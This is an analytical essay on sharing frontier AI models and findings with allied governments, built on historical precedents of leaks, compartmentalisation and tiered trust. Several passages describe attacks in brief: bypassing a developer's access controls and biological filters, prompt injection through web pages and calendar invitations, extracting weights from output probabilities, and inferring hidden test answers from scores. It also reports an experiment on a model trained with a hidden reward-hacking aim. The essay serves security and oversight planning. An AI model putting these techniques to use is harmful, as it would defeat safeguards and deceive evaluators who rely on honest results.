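Spying in the 1940s is unusually well documented because of those decoded Soviet messages. American investigators identified Hall from them but never charged him, partly because a trial would have revealed that they could read the messages. The public learned about him in the 1990s, and about Seborer only in 2019. For most later periods, and for most countries other than the Soviet Union, historians have nothing comparable. Leaks to the public, such as Snowden's and Teixeira's, are nearly certain to be discovered, which makes them look more common relative to spying than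 they are.

Counting only public exposures can miss secrets that leaked to another government, as happened at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. Roughly 10,000 people worked there, and the public heard almost nothing about it until the 1970s. But John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies, worked there for about a year and passed decoded German messages to Moscow.

Selection also biases estimates of the leak rate upward, because books and trials are about secrets that leaked. A joint project that kept its secrets for 30 years is rarely written about. A fair estimate would start from a list of shared secrets, chosen without regard to whether they leaked, and then count the leaks from each. Governments could do this with their own classified files.

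The record supports planning an AI agreement on the assumption that any secret held by more than a few dozen people for years will leak at least once, and that the leak will go undiscovered for years. The record is too imprecise to show that one close ally is safe and another is not.

### Unauthorised access to Mythos

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on April 21 that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos Preview, a restricted frontier model, on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had used it regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* says they went through a contractor's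 computer environment and guessed the model's web address.

In August Anthropic described what appears to be the same incident in a report on the risks of its models, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* summarises. A few contractors at companies that label training data had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip, contained it within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

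As in the older cases, an outsider noticed what the owner had missed. But this incident ended much better because Anthropic could cut off the intruders' access, while no government could cut off Moscow's access to the secrets Fuchs had passed on. By every account the failure was among Anthropic's own suppliers, and there is no sign that a Glasswing partner or an allied government was involved.

Anthropic disclosed a much larger gap in the same report. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters against biological misuse did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with Anthropic's models and rate them. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. Outside vendors screened them, often poorly, and Anthropic conceded that a malicious person could probably have been hired. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the records of flagged conversations.

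Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own staff or from deliberate tests of the safeguards. Employees read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That is fairly reassuring about this gap, but the company concluded that others like it probably exist.

An allied testing institute might have 50 people using an unprotected model. For 50,000 contractors to pose no more total risk, each would have to be a thousand times less likely to misuse it than each tester, which is very hard to believe if the contractors are weakly screened.

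### Thefts from AI companies

People have stolen secrets other than model weights from AI companies. In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum where employees discussed their work. OpenAI told its staff but not the public, who learned of it from the New York Times more than a year later. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, spent about a year copying confidential files on the company's AI chips and data centres to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. Google discovered the copying months after it ended, and a jury later convicted him.

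AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) describes a more recent, friendly break-in. Anthropic confirmed in October that researchers from a firm called Cathedral had used an AI agent to find a way into its internal systems in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages, but not source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring detected some of the activity.

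Methods leak through meeting notes and chat messages. RAND explains that a company can gather its weights on a few secure servers, but insights about how to build a model are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A spy can learn one by looking at a colleague's screen. The old formula counts people, so it suits alignment techniques and test findings fairly well, but it suits weights less well because a hacker can steal them without help from anyone with access. For weights, it makes more sense to count the sites that hold a copy and estimate how often a capable intruder gets into each.

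Companies have started to treat leaks as an espionage problem. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It also quotes the head of the intelligence firm Strider, who says foreign states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries.

### How well the companies guard their weights

The usual scale for rating the security of model weights comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report lists 38 distinct ways to steal or misuse the weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should probably stop.

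| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The Financial Times made the latest assessment public on December 4, 2026, citing two people familiar with the reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays the assessment's finding that both companies are at level 3 or just below. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at level 3 and that China could defeat such protection.

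Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. That is a fair reason to doubt the exact score, since outsiders can't see every defence or gap. But in its own August report, Anthropic treated sophisticated insiders, and states that combine several software flaws unknown to anyone else, as beyond what its safeguards could handle. It added that no other frontier developer could stop them either. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, another assessment from 2026, also puts the leading companies at about level 3.

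Companies may find it hard to keep even that position. The levels describe attackers by what they could do in 2024, and a criminal gang with a model like Mythos can now look for flaws that once took a state agency to find. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May, is a first draft of requirements for level 5. It is meant to be a standard that a company can follow while still getting its research done, which matters because staff have reason to get round a rule that slows everyone's work. ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) likewise warns that stronger security could hurt the two companies badly.

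### Whether an ally adds much risk

An ally with hosted access has no copy of the weights, so it adds almost nothing to the risk that someone steals them. It can still leak passwords, outputs and test findings.

An ally that holds a copy of the weights gives thieves another place to steal them from. How much this adds to the risk depends on how secure the company's own copy is. Suppose the ally's copy has a 20% chance of being stolen over some period. If the company's copy has a 90% chance of being stolen in that time, the ally's copy raises the chance that somebody steals the model from 90% to 92%. If the company's chance is only 10%, the total rises from 10% to 28%. The first case may be closer to the truth if the company is at level 3 and the thief is a determined state.

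But a second theft is harmless only if the same thief commits both. If China has already stolen a model from California, criminals who then steal it from a European ministry can do further damage. Thieves might also steal the ally's copy first, which would shorten the owner's lead.

The two risks are also linked, because thieves choose their targets. A spy has little reason to prefer the ally's copy while the company's is just as easy to steal. Once the company reaches level 5, every capable intruder will try the ally's copy instead, and much of the money spent on the company's defences will be wasted. An agreement to lend weights would therefore need to require the ally to match the company's security, and raise both together. Some allies could do this more easily than the companies can, because their intelligence agencies have guarded secrets against hostile states for decades.

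The companies' poor security is a much weaker reason to share findings freely than to share access to a model. A small group can keep a finding on paper or on a few isolated computers, as the American agencies and the two companies may be doing with the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December. If 40 Americans know the method and the American government tells 20 equally trustworthy British mathematicians, the expected number of leaks rises by half. If the same 20 people received accounts on a model that 50,000 contractors already used, the rise would be too small to notice.

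## Compartmentalisation: limiting what each partner learns

A government can also reduce the harm from a leak by telling each partner less. It can divide up the work, restrict who reads a document, seal the equipment it sells, or answer only certain kinds of question. Allies have tried all of these, and sometimes the people who were denied information needed it for their own safety.

### Dividing the work by need to know

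Under the need-to-know rule, people learn a secret only if their work requires it, however trustworthy they are. In late 1942 the American chemist James Conant applied the rule to Britain as a whole. Until then British and American scientists had exchanged atomic research fairly freely. According to the National Security Archive's *MPC Minutes* (1942), in November the committee in charge of the American project still wanted to share the Chicago reactor work freely, through Arthur Compton for the Americans and Hans von Halban for the British. But the US Army was about to start building factories, and Conant thought the two countries should exchange less.

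Conant argued in a letter of December 14 to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that the only reason for allies to share military secrets was to help win the war they were fighting together. Britain was not producing uranium-235 or plutonium, so learning how the Americans did it would not help Britain win. Conant added that withholding this knowledge would make secrecy easier to control. Wellerstein (2012), in *Conant on the Role of the British in the Manhattan Project*, notes that Conant and Bush also suspected the British of wanting the knowledge for trade and prestige after the war, though Conant left this out of the letter.

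The next day Bush (1942), in *Present Status and Future Program*, asked the vice-president, the secretary of war and the army chief of staff for clear instructions on exchanging information with the British. President Roosevelt approved the restriction, and in January 1943 Conant set it out in a memorandum for the British. The British could still exchange information on some work they were doing themselves, but most of the project was now closed to them.

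In response, the British stopped sending scientists to America, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. The joint British and Canadian laboratory in Montreal, which was designing a reactor, fell behind. On February 16, 1943, Churchill complained that the US War Department wanted news of British experiments "while refusing altogether any information about theirs" (Churchill, 1943, *Hopkins Papers*).

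The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) reopened part of the project that August. It promised "full and effective interchange" in research, but only between people working on the same part of the research. For large plants, the two sides would share whatever information a joint committee thought would help finish the bomb soonest. Robert Norris, biographer of General Leslie Groves, points out in a comment on Wellerstein's essay that the wording about plants suited Groves, who ran the project and wanted to tell the British as little as possible.

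| Area | After the January 1943 memorandum | After the Quebec Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design | Closed | British scientists worked on it at Los Alamos |
| Electromagnetic separation of uranium | Closed | A British team joined the work at Berkeley |
| Research reactors | Exchange stopped during the quarrel | Montreal received data from two American sites |
| Plutonium production at Hanford, in Washington state | Closed | Almost entirely closed |
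| Chemistry of plutonium | Closed | Still closed to Montreal |

These divisions held only partly. James Chadwick, who led the British mission, saw Hanford only once, but his colleagues learned much about plutonium at Los Alamos, because nobody could design a plutonium bomb without knowing how the metal behaved. Groves also let Montreal have some used uranium from an American reactor, and the chemists there worked out for themselves how to extract the plutonium. Conant had foreseen part of the trouble when he wrote in his letter that the line between research and development was "nebulous" and that the same people often did both.

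Wellerstein concludes that Conant was right about secrecy, since the most damaging atomic spy came to Los Alamos with the British, but wrong to think the British had nothing to contribute. Scientists from both countries talked most freely at Los Alamos, which helped them finish the bomb but also gave a spy more to report.

### Codewords and originator control

The codebreakers restricted access by type of information instead of by country. In the BRUSA agreement of 1943, the US War Department and Britain's codebreaking school promised to exchange everything they had on Axis military signals. *Forging a Democratic Decision Advantage* (von Stein and Miner, 2023) reports that the agreement also set security rules for Ultra, the intelligence from German messages that the British had decrypted. Several hundred Americans went to work at Bletchley Park. Only people on a list of approved readers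 could see Ultra, so an approved American had access that an unapproved British general did not.

A codeword compartment adds a second test to the ordinary security clearance. The agency gives each sensitive source a codeword and prints it on every page that draws on that source. Before reading such a page, an officer must attend a briefing on the source and sign a promise to protect it. In the Second World War, special liaison officers brought commanders in the field messages from Ultra, the intelligence the Allies got by breaking German ciphers, and destroyed each message afterwards. Commanders were not supposed to act on a message unless the Germans could explain the action some other way, so the Allies sometimes sent a reconnaissance plane over a convoy they already knew about. Germany went on using its Enigma cipher machines until the end of the war, though the Soviet Union learned from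 a spy that Britain was reading Enigma messages.

Under originator control, an approved reader usually needs the supplying agency's consent even to quote the information in a new report. American agencies now stamp some documents subject to this rule ORCON, short for "originator controlled". The UKUSA Agreement of 1946 applied the same idea between countries by forbidding each party to share information with third parties without the other's consent.

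The *Quebec Agreement* contained an early version of the rule, which soon conflicted with patent arrangements Britain had already made with French nuclear scientists who fled there in 1940, including Halban. In November 1944 a British minister let Halban visit liberated Paris, where he told his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, about some of the work in Montreal. Groves was furious. The British thought they were honouring an obligation to France, but the Americans had never agreed to it. An AI partner may have similar obligations, such as to the European Union, so the supplier should ask about them before sharing anything.

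### Equipment the buyer cannot open

A seller can also hand over a machine without explaining how it works. The F-35 fighter runs on millions of lines of software, and in 2009 a Pentagon official confirmed that no partner country would receive the source code, the readable form of a program that engineers need to change it. That included Britain, which had threatened three years earlier to leave the programme over its freedom to operate the aircraft. The United States offered to make software changes for its partners instead. Foreign specialists can work at laboratories on an air base in Florida, where they prepare the data files the aircraft uses to identify the radars and missiles it is facing.

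The partners got a very capable aircraft, and the United States kept its source code. But they need American help to update it, and for a time its maintenance system sent more data about their flights to the United States than some of them liked. In March 2025, European politicians worried that the United States could disable the jets remotely. The Pentagon denied that the aircraft had a kill switch, but a partner without the source code can't easily check. Israel, which wanted more independence, negotiated the right to add its own electronic systems.

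A pilot can fly an F-35 for years without learning how to write its software. Partners can similarly use a hosted AI model without access to its inner workings, though they may be able to copy it by distillation.

### Negative guidance

In the 1970s the United States helped France with nuclear warheads by commenting on French ideas instead of describing American ones. American law restricted what officials could tell France about warhead design, so French designers described what they were considering and the Americans told them whether they were on the right track. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed this in 1989 in the magazine *Foreign Policy*. The History News Network's *Documents from Nixon and Ford Administrations Show U.S. Assistance* (2011) compares the method to a game of twenty questions.

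Such answers can save a team years of work, even if the expert giving them never shows it a drawing. Suppose a team has eight possible designs, only one of which works, and each takes a year to build and test. Trying them in random order takes four and a half years on average. If an expert will answer any yes-or-no question, the team can find the right design with three questions, because each answer can halve the list. Twenty questions can pick one option out of about a million.

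Officials in Washington understood that the exchange could become hard to control. *Nuclear Cooperation with France* (Sonnenfeldt, 1973), a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, listed six areas of help, including negative guidance on the trigger for France's fusion warhead. The attached plan put one Pentagon official, John Foster, in personal charge of that subject. It also placed an American colonel in Paris to attend every meeting and kept all the records in a single file. The Americans could pass on nothing classified Secret or above, except information about Soviet missile defences.

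In May 1973 an American official warned that an open-ended series of technical questions might lead somewhere neither side intended. French specialists seemed to be exploring every possible improvement to their missiles, whether or not France needed it. The official wanted to ask France first what its forces were for, and then answer only the questions relevant to that purpose. By December 1974 a Pentagon summary of the missile aid and safety talks, *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974), was describing possible areas of expansion.

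Ullman thought the programme had almost certainly broken American law. The first Bush administration replied that it had complied with the Atomic Energy Act throughout, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*. Ullman conceded that much of the technology was unclassified and that the talks had mostly avoided the design of actual weapons. In WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, the French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais adds that, as far as outsiders know, France received nothing it could not have developed alone. That is a fair argument that France would have built good warheads anyway, but a weaker argument that American help didn't let it build them sooner.

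Tertrais also finds signs that Washington kept Britain informed about the cooperation, despite apparently promising France that it would not. The Americans learned about French weapons from every question the French asked, and the French could only trust them to keep the designs they discussed secret.

The plan for France also limited safety advice. American officials could discuss safety techniques and devices only in ways that would not let the French infer how American warheads worked. A government that follows this rule may withhold advice that would prevent an accident.

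### What the workers at Oak Ridge didn't know

This nearly happened inside the American bomb project. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, separated the explosive form of uranium for the designers at Los Alamos. The Army kept the two sites apart, so most people at Oak Ridge did not know what the uranium was for. In *Los Alamos From Below*, Feynman says the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on visiting because the plant kept getting its measurements wrong. Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large bottle of uranium dissolved in water, and learned that they planned to handle the purified uranium in the same way.

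The Army had worked out how much uranium a bomb needed and concluded that the plant would never hold that much at once. It did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far better at splitting uranium. In water, about a hundredth of that amount could start a chain reaction and kill the people nearby with radiation.

Los Alamos calculated safe limits and sent Richard Feynman to deliver them. He found more danger than Segrè had, including two large stacks of uranium boxes on opposite sides of a wall. A colonel wanted him to give the staff a set of rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them, and that Los Alamos would take no responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. The colonel agreed. The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to make their own calculations and redesigned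 the plant.

Feynman told the story three decades later to entertain an audience, and he is its hero, so he may have embellished it. Still, the story shows why an explanation can be safer than a rule. Someone who knows that neutrons pass through walls will also check the boxes in the next room, which someone told only to keep boxes apart may forget.

He tells a second story about young technicians who ran calculating machines at Los Alamos without knowing what the numbers meant. They finished three problems in nine months. After he got permission to tell them they were helping build a bomb, they finished nine in three months. Secrecy probably explains only part of the difference, because their previous supervisor had neglected them and they also began working on several problems at once.

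The 9/11 Commission found similar damage inside American intelligence. The CIA learned in early 2000 that one future hijacker had an American visa and that another had flown to Los Angeles, but it did not put them on a watchlist until August 2001. Officials could be punished for sharing too much but were rarely rewarded for sharing well. The commission wanted agencies to first write each report in the most widely shareable form that was still useful, and to keep details of sources and methods separate for those who needed them. But wider sharing after 2001 gave leakers like Snowden and Teixeira access to more secrets.

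An ally that runs an American AI model in its ministries is in much the same position as Oak Ridge. Suppose an American tester finds that a web page can hijack the model with hidden instructions, but only tells the ally to block outside web pages. The ally may still let the model read calendar invitations from strangers, which can carry the same instructions. A one-sentence explanation would prevent that mistake and reveal much less than the working attack would. The supplier can therefore often explain a danger while keeping the working attack secret.

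### Testing through a restricted interface

An allied tester can examine a model through hosted access. The developer decides which safeguards to switch off, how many prompts to allow, and whether to show the model's reasoning as well as its final answer. AISI and CAISI have already tested frontier models this way. In 2025, the competitors Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models through their ordinary interfaces, with some safeguards relaxed.

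More detailed answers can reveal more about the model itself. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues worked out the last layer of weights of two small, old OpenAI models for under $20 of queries, using information the interface gave about the probability of each possible next word. The rest of the weights remained secret, and OpenAI then changed the interface. But honest testers can use the same probabilities to measure how close a model came to giving a dangerous answer.

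The tester's prompts give something away too. A question about a pathogen, for example, may reveal a method that the company did not know.

### Secure rooms for visiting evaluators

If a tester needs to see more, the developer can invite them to work on site. The visitor leaves phones and drives at the door and uses a computer with no internet connection. The developer checks what the visitor brings in and reads any notes before the visitor takes them out. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let lawyers for authors suing it inspect its training data on such a computer in its San Francisco office. This is good evidence that an AI company can let outsiders examine very sensitive material, though the agreement covered training data, not model weights. Most publicly known government tests of frontier models have used remote accounts.

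Whoever runs the room where testing takes place also has power over the visiting tester's work. In the New York Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, the newspaper's lawyers lost much of what they had saved on a machine OpenAI provided, and the two sides disagreed about the cause. An allied tester should therefore be able to keep a sealed copy of the results.

From 2010, security-cleared staff in Banbury, England, used a room like this to examine the source code of Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone equipment, under the supervision of British intelligence. They found many faults, but in 2018 their oversight board said it could give only limited assurance, partly because the inspectors could not confirm that the code they read was the code running in British networks.

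Testers of an AI model have the same problem, since they need to know that the model they are testing is the one on the public servers. This is easier to check for the weights, because a computer can turn any file into a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. If the fingerprints of the tested weights and the public ones match, the weights are the same. The testers must still trust whoever takes the fingerprint on the public servers, and must separately check the filters and hidden instructions around the model.

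### Private tests that the developer runs

The developer can also run the test itself and tell the ally only the score. Companies already publish many such scores when they release a model. With this approach, the ally needs no access to the weights and no visit to the developer, but it has to trust that the developer ran the test honestly and tried hard to draw out dangerous abilities.

If the ally wrote the test, it must also hand over the questions. Epoch AI, a research group, faced this difficulty with FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that OpenAI paid for. Critics doubted the high score of OpenAI's model because OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch had arranged to withhold some problems so that it could check the score.

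A developer can work out hidden test answers from its scores. Suppose an ally keeps the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions secret and tells the developer only how many its model got right. The developer can change one answer at a time, resubmit the set, and see whether the score rises or falls. After 101 submissions, it knows every answer. The ally has then given negative guidance by accident, which it can prevent by limiting the number of attempts, rounding the scores and replacing old questions.

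The owner of a secret can sometimes write a version that is safe to share. In 2025 the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons wanted Anthropic to detect dangerous nuclear questions, but could not give the company classified facts. Anthropic would not give the agency its customers' conversations. The agency supplied a list of warning signs, which Anthropic used to write artificial conversations and train a classifier. In early tests on artificial conversations, the classifier flagged about 95% of the dangerous ones and none of the harmless ones.

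### Revealing a score without the model or the test

Cryptography could remove some of the need for trust. In a zero-knowledge proof, one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. The developer publishes a fingerprint of its weights, then runs the test and produces a proof that a model with that fingerprint gave the test answers. The ally checks the proof without seeing the weights.

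In 2024 researchers at the University of Waterloo produced such proofs for language models with up to 13 billion weights. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to create and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, a test with 1,000 questions would take more than ten days on the same equipment. Frontier models are far larger, and testing an AI agent may require thousands of steps for one task. The method also hides only the model, so the developer still sees the questions. Cryptographers can hide both, but doing so takes much more computing.

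A secure enclave, which relies on special hardware, is faster. It is a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner should not be able to read it. It also issues a signed statement of which program it is running. The developer and the ally first agree on a program that runs the test and releases only the score. After they check the signed statement to confirm that the enclave is running that program, the developer sends in the encrypted model and the ally sends in the encrypted questions.

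OpenMined, a non-profit organisation that builds privacy software, tried this with Anthropic and AISI in 2024. They used a small public model and public questions as stand-ins, so the pilot showed that the procedure works but put no valuable secret at risk. In October 2025 other researchers broke the protection on recent Intel and AMD server chips with equipment costing less than $1,000. They had to attach it to the machine, so an enclave may not protect the ally's questions if it is in the developer's building, or the weights if it is in the ally's. The two sides could put the computer in a room that neither can enter alone, but that would bring back some of the trouble and expense that the enclave was meant to avoid.

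### Research that still needs the weights

A score shows an ally how a model did on one test, but some dangers don't show up in a model's answers. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden aim of exploiting flaws in the reward models used in its training, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong. The three teams with the weights and training data found the aim, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. Four teams is a very small sample, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights, but the result suggests that an ally with an ordinary account could miss a serious fault.

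Interpretability research needs the weights, and so does a search for a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave only in rare circumstances. Researchers also have to change the weights to test how easily a thief could remove a model's safeguards.

The ally can do all of this work without having its own copy of the model. The National Deep Inference Fabric, an American research service, lets scientists run interpretability experiments on large models hosted on its computers and sends back the results. The weights of these models are public, so theft isn't a concern. A developer offering the same service for a secret model would need to limit how much internal data each experiment could return, because enough of that data would reveal the weights.

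The developer can also bring allied researchers into the company, as the Americans did at Los Alamos. This suits research that nobody can plan in advance, such as following up a strange result by examining another part of the model. Ho and colleagues worry that an international safety project would draw researchers away from the frontier companies. Sending the project's staff to work inside those companies would reduce that problem. But visitors who spend months there will learn how the company trains its models and take that knowledge home.

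## Tiered trust: deciding which allies get what

A government with many allies also has to decide which parts of a secret to share with each one. It can judge each request separately, but governments often save time by sorting allies into groups and giving each group a standard level of access. An ally's access then depends on the criteria used for sorting.

### Five criteria

A supplier deciding what to share with an ally can assess how well the ally vets its people, guards its computers and punishes leaks. It can also assess political alignment, or how far the ally's government shares its goals. The ally may offer something in return, such as chips, intelligence or skilled testers. If the ally already knows most of what the supplier would tell it, sharing adds little risk. Exposure to attack matters too, because a country that hackers attack every week needs a defensive tool more than one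 they ignore.

The table applies these criteria to four American partners. The entries are rough judgements.

| Criterion | Favours | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Security practice | New Zealand, which has handled American secrets for decades | Ukraine, where Russian agents have repeatedly got into the security services |
| Political alignment | The Netherlands, which joined American limits on selling chip-making machines to China | France, which has long insisted on its independence from Washington |
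| What it offers | The Netherlands, home of the only maker of the most advanced of those machines | New Zealand, which has no chip industry or frontier model |
| What it already knows | France, which has its own leading AI developer, Mistral | The Netherlands, which has none |
| Exposure to attack | Ukraine | New Zealand |

A supplier that combines an ally's security practice, alignment with its aims, and exposure to threats into one score may let a strength hide a weakness, and share model weights with a friendly government whose networks can't protect them. It is safer to choose the main criterion according to what is being shared. Security practice matters most for weights and harmful outputs, because a thief can use them directly. Alignment matters most for training methods, because an ally can apply them to any purpose it likes. Exposure matters most for warnings and for hosted models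 that find software flaws.

### Second and third parties in signals intelligence

The UKUSA Agreement of 1946 created tiers that are still in use. Britain and the United States defined third parties as everyone outside the United States, the British Empire and the Dominions (self-governing countries such as Canada). A later revision named Canada, Australia and New Zealand as collaborators. American officials now call those three countries and Britain "second parties".

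Second parties exchange most of their signals intelligence by default and have a general understanding that they will not spy on each other. A third party receives what its separate deal with the NSA covers. NSA documents that Snowden copied list more than 30 third parties, including Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and Ethiopia. According to one of the documents, the agency can target the communications of most third parties, and often does.

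The third parties include both Germany and Ethiopia, so political alignment alone can't explain the group. Many were included because they had something to offer, often a useful location. Norway, for example, could listen to Soviet forces in the Arctic. The division between second and third parties has more to do with the 1940s, when the Commonwealth countries were already working with British and American codebreakers. No third party has become a second party since, however well it has kept secrets.

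### The "substantial progress" rule

Under the Atomic Energy Act as amended in 1958, the president could give another country information to improve its nuclear weapons only if that country had made "substantial progress" in developing them. The congressional committee responsible explained that a country needed more than theoretical knowledge and a few tests to qualify. It had to be able to make a variety of weapons alone, with its own laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff.

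In practice this admitted only Britain, which had tested a fission bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. Britain signed its agreement with the United States on July 3, 1958, the day after President Eisenhower signed the amendment. Other NATO members could learn enough to plan their defence, train troops to use American weapons and build aircraft to carry them, but not how to design a warhead.

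The rule is a strict form of the marginal-risk test, because helping a country that can already build many kinds of bomb does not create a new nuclear power. The president also had to find that sharing would not be an unreasonable risk to American security. France had arguably made substantial progress by 1968, when it tested a hydrogen bomb, but it never got an agreement like Britain's. In the 1970s, American officials helped it through negative guidance instead.

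A similar rule for AI would offer training methods to allies that already have a strong developer, and only hosted access to the rest. It would limit proliferation but also give allies a reason to start their own programmes.

### AUKUS and its exemptions

Pillar II of AUKUS covers joint work on AI, quantum technology and other advanced equipment. American companies used to need a licence for much of what they shared with British and Australian partners. In December 2023 Congress offered the two countries a general exemption if the State Department certified that their export controls were comparable to American ones.

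*When will AUKUS allies receive US export control exemptions?* (Harris, 2024) reported that the US State Department did not certify Australia and the United Kingdom for an export control exemption in April 2024. Australia had just passed a law making it a crime to give controlled technology to certain foreigners without a permit, even inside Australia. The department certified both countries that August, and the exemption took effect on September 1.

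The exemption depends on the technology as well as the country. According to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, about 70% of defence trade between the partners became eligible for it. But many of the items that matter most to AUKUS projects are on an Excluded Technologies List, so scientists from the three countries still struggle to develop advanced equipment together. One reason for American caution is Canada's experience. Canada had a similar exemption for decades, but Washington cut it back in the early 2000s after technology inadvertently reached Iran.

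Allies in the top tier can still have incompatible security systems. In *Washington Built the AI Infrastructure AUKUS Needs*, Sofi (2026) notes that the United States and Australia do not recognise each other's security clearances, so a researcher on a joint project needs vetting twice. He also points to the Genesis Mission, an American programme that opens government supercomputers to AI research. All 24 organisations in the agreements announced in December 2025 were American. Sofi proposes giving allies tiered access, with advance approval for agreed defence priorities and individual review for more exploratory work.

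### How allies lose their place

In 1948 the United States stopped sending classified information to Australia because decoded Soviet messages had revealed leaks from the Australian foreign ministry. Australia gradually regained access by improving its security, which included founding a new security service, ASIO, in 1949.

New Zealand lost access for a different reason. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, banned nuclear-armed ships from its ports. The US Navy would neither confirm nor deny that a given ship carried nuclear weapons, so in February 1985 New Zealand refused a visit by the destroyer USS *Buchanan*. The United States stopped sharing much of its intelligence with New Zealand and ended joint exercises. Britain and Australia went on sharing their own material, but under originator control they could not pass on American reports without US consent.

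New Zealand had not leaked anything. It stayed in the Five Eyes, partly because it could still contribute, and in 1989 it opened a station at Waihopai to intercept satellite communications. The United States reportedly restored full intelligence sharing only in 2009. New Zealand kept its ban despite the original American demand, and regained full access by becoming useful and friendly again.

The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in July 2019, for political reasons and because of a technical danger. Turkey had planned to buy 100 of the jets and made more than 900 of their parts, but it had also bought the S-400, a Russian air-defence system. Operating the two side by side might have improved the S-400 radar's ability to recognise the F-35. The removal came five days after the first S-400 parts arrived on July 12.

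When the United States removed Turkey from the F-35 program, some Turkish pilots had already trained in Arizona, but the first Turkish jets were still on American soil, so Washington kept the jets. An AI supplier that hosts its model can likewise cut off an ally's access, because the ally has no copy of the model. But an ally's contributions make it more expensive to remove. The Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million on finding new suppliers for the Turkish parts.

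### The diffusion rule

The Biden administration published the first formal American tiers for AI in January 2025, a week before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion covered advanced chips and the weights of very powerful models.

| Tier | Who was in it | Chips | Controlled model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members | Few limits | Companies based there could generally hold them without a licence |
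| Middle | About 120 countries, including Poland, Estonia, Israel, India and Switzerland | A cap of roughly 50,000 per country through 2027, with exceptions | A licence, which the government would normally refuse |
| Bottom | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo | Almost none | None |

The control on weights applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, unless the developer had published the weights. It didn't stop foreigners from using a hosted model, so an Estonian ministry could have used an American model whose weights it could not have held. The directive of June 2026 barred foreigners from doing either.

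A middle-tier government that aligned its technology security rules with Washington's could double its cap, and a company could avoid the cap by meeting strict security standards at its data centres. But the rule included no explanation of why Ireland was in the top tier and Poland was not. Estonia and Poland are NATO members and frequent targets of Russian hackers, so a ranking by exposure to attack would have put both near the top.

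On May 13, 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule was due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. The Commerce Department said the rule had insulted dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Rescinding the rule removed the published tiers, but the government kept its power to restrict exports case by case.

### Pax Silica and the G7's "trusted partners"

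In December 2025 Washington launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agreed to cooperate on securing chips, minerals and other AI supplies. Its early members included Japan, South Korea and Israel. Countries qualify largely through what they can offer, but membership does not entitle them to use American models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that the EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026 while Washington was still restricting their access to those models. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they should join, work with American suppliers where they could, and "build around what we can't".

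Allies asked for a more direct exchange at the G7 summit in Evian, France, that month. Four days after the June directive, diplomats described a possible scheme to exempt a limited number of "trusted partners" from the ban on foreigners. According to Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026), several delegates raised the idea with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick around the opening dinner, and the partners might be countries or companies. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued at a working lunch that sharing was in both sides' interest because their financial systems were connected. The National quotes diplomats calling the talks "delicate and evolving".

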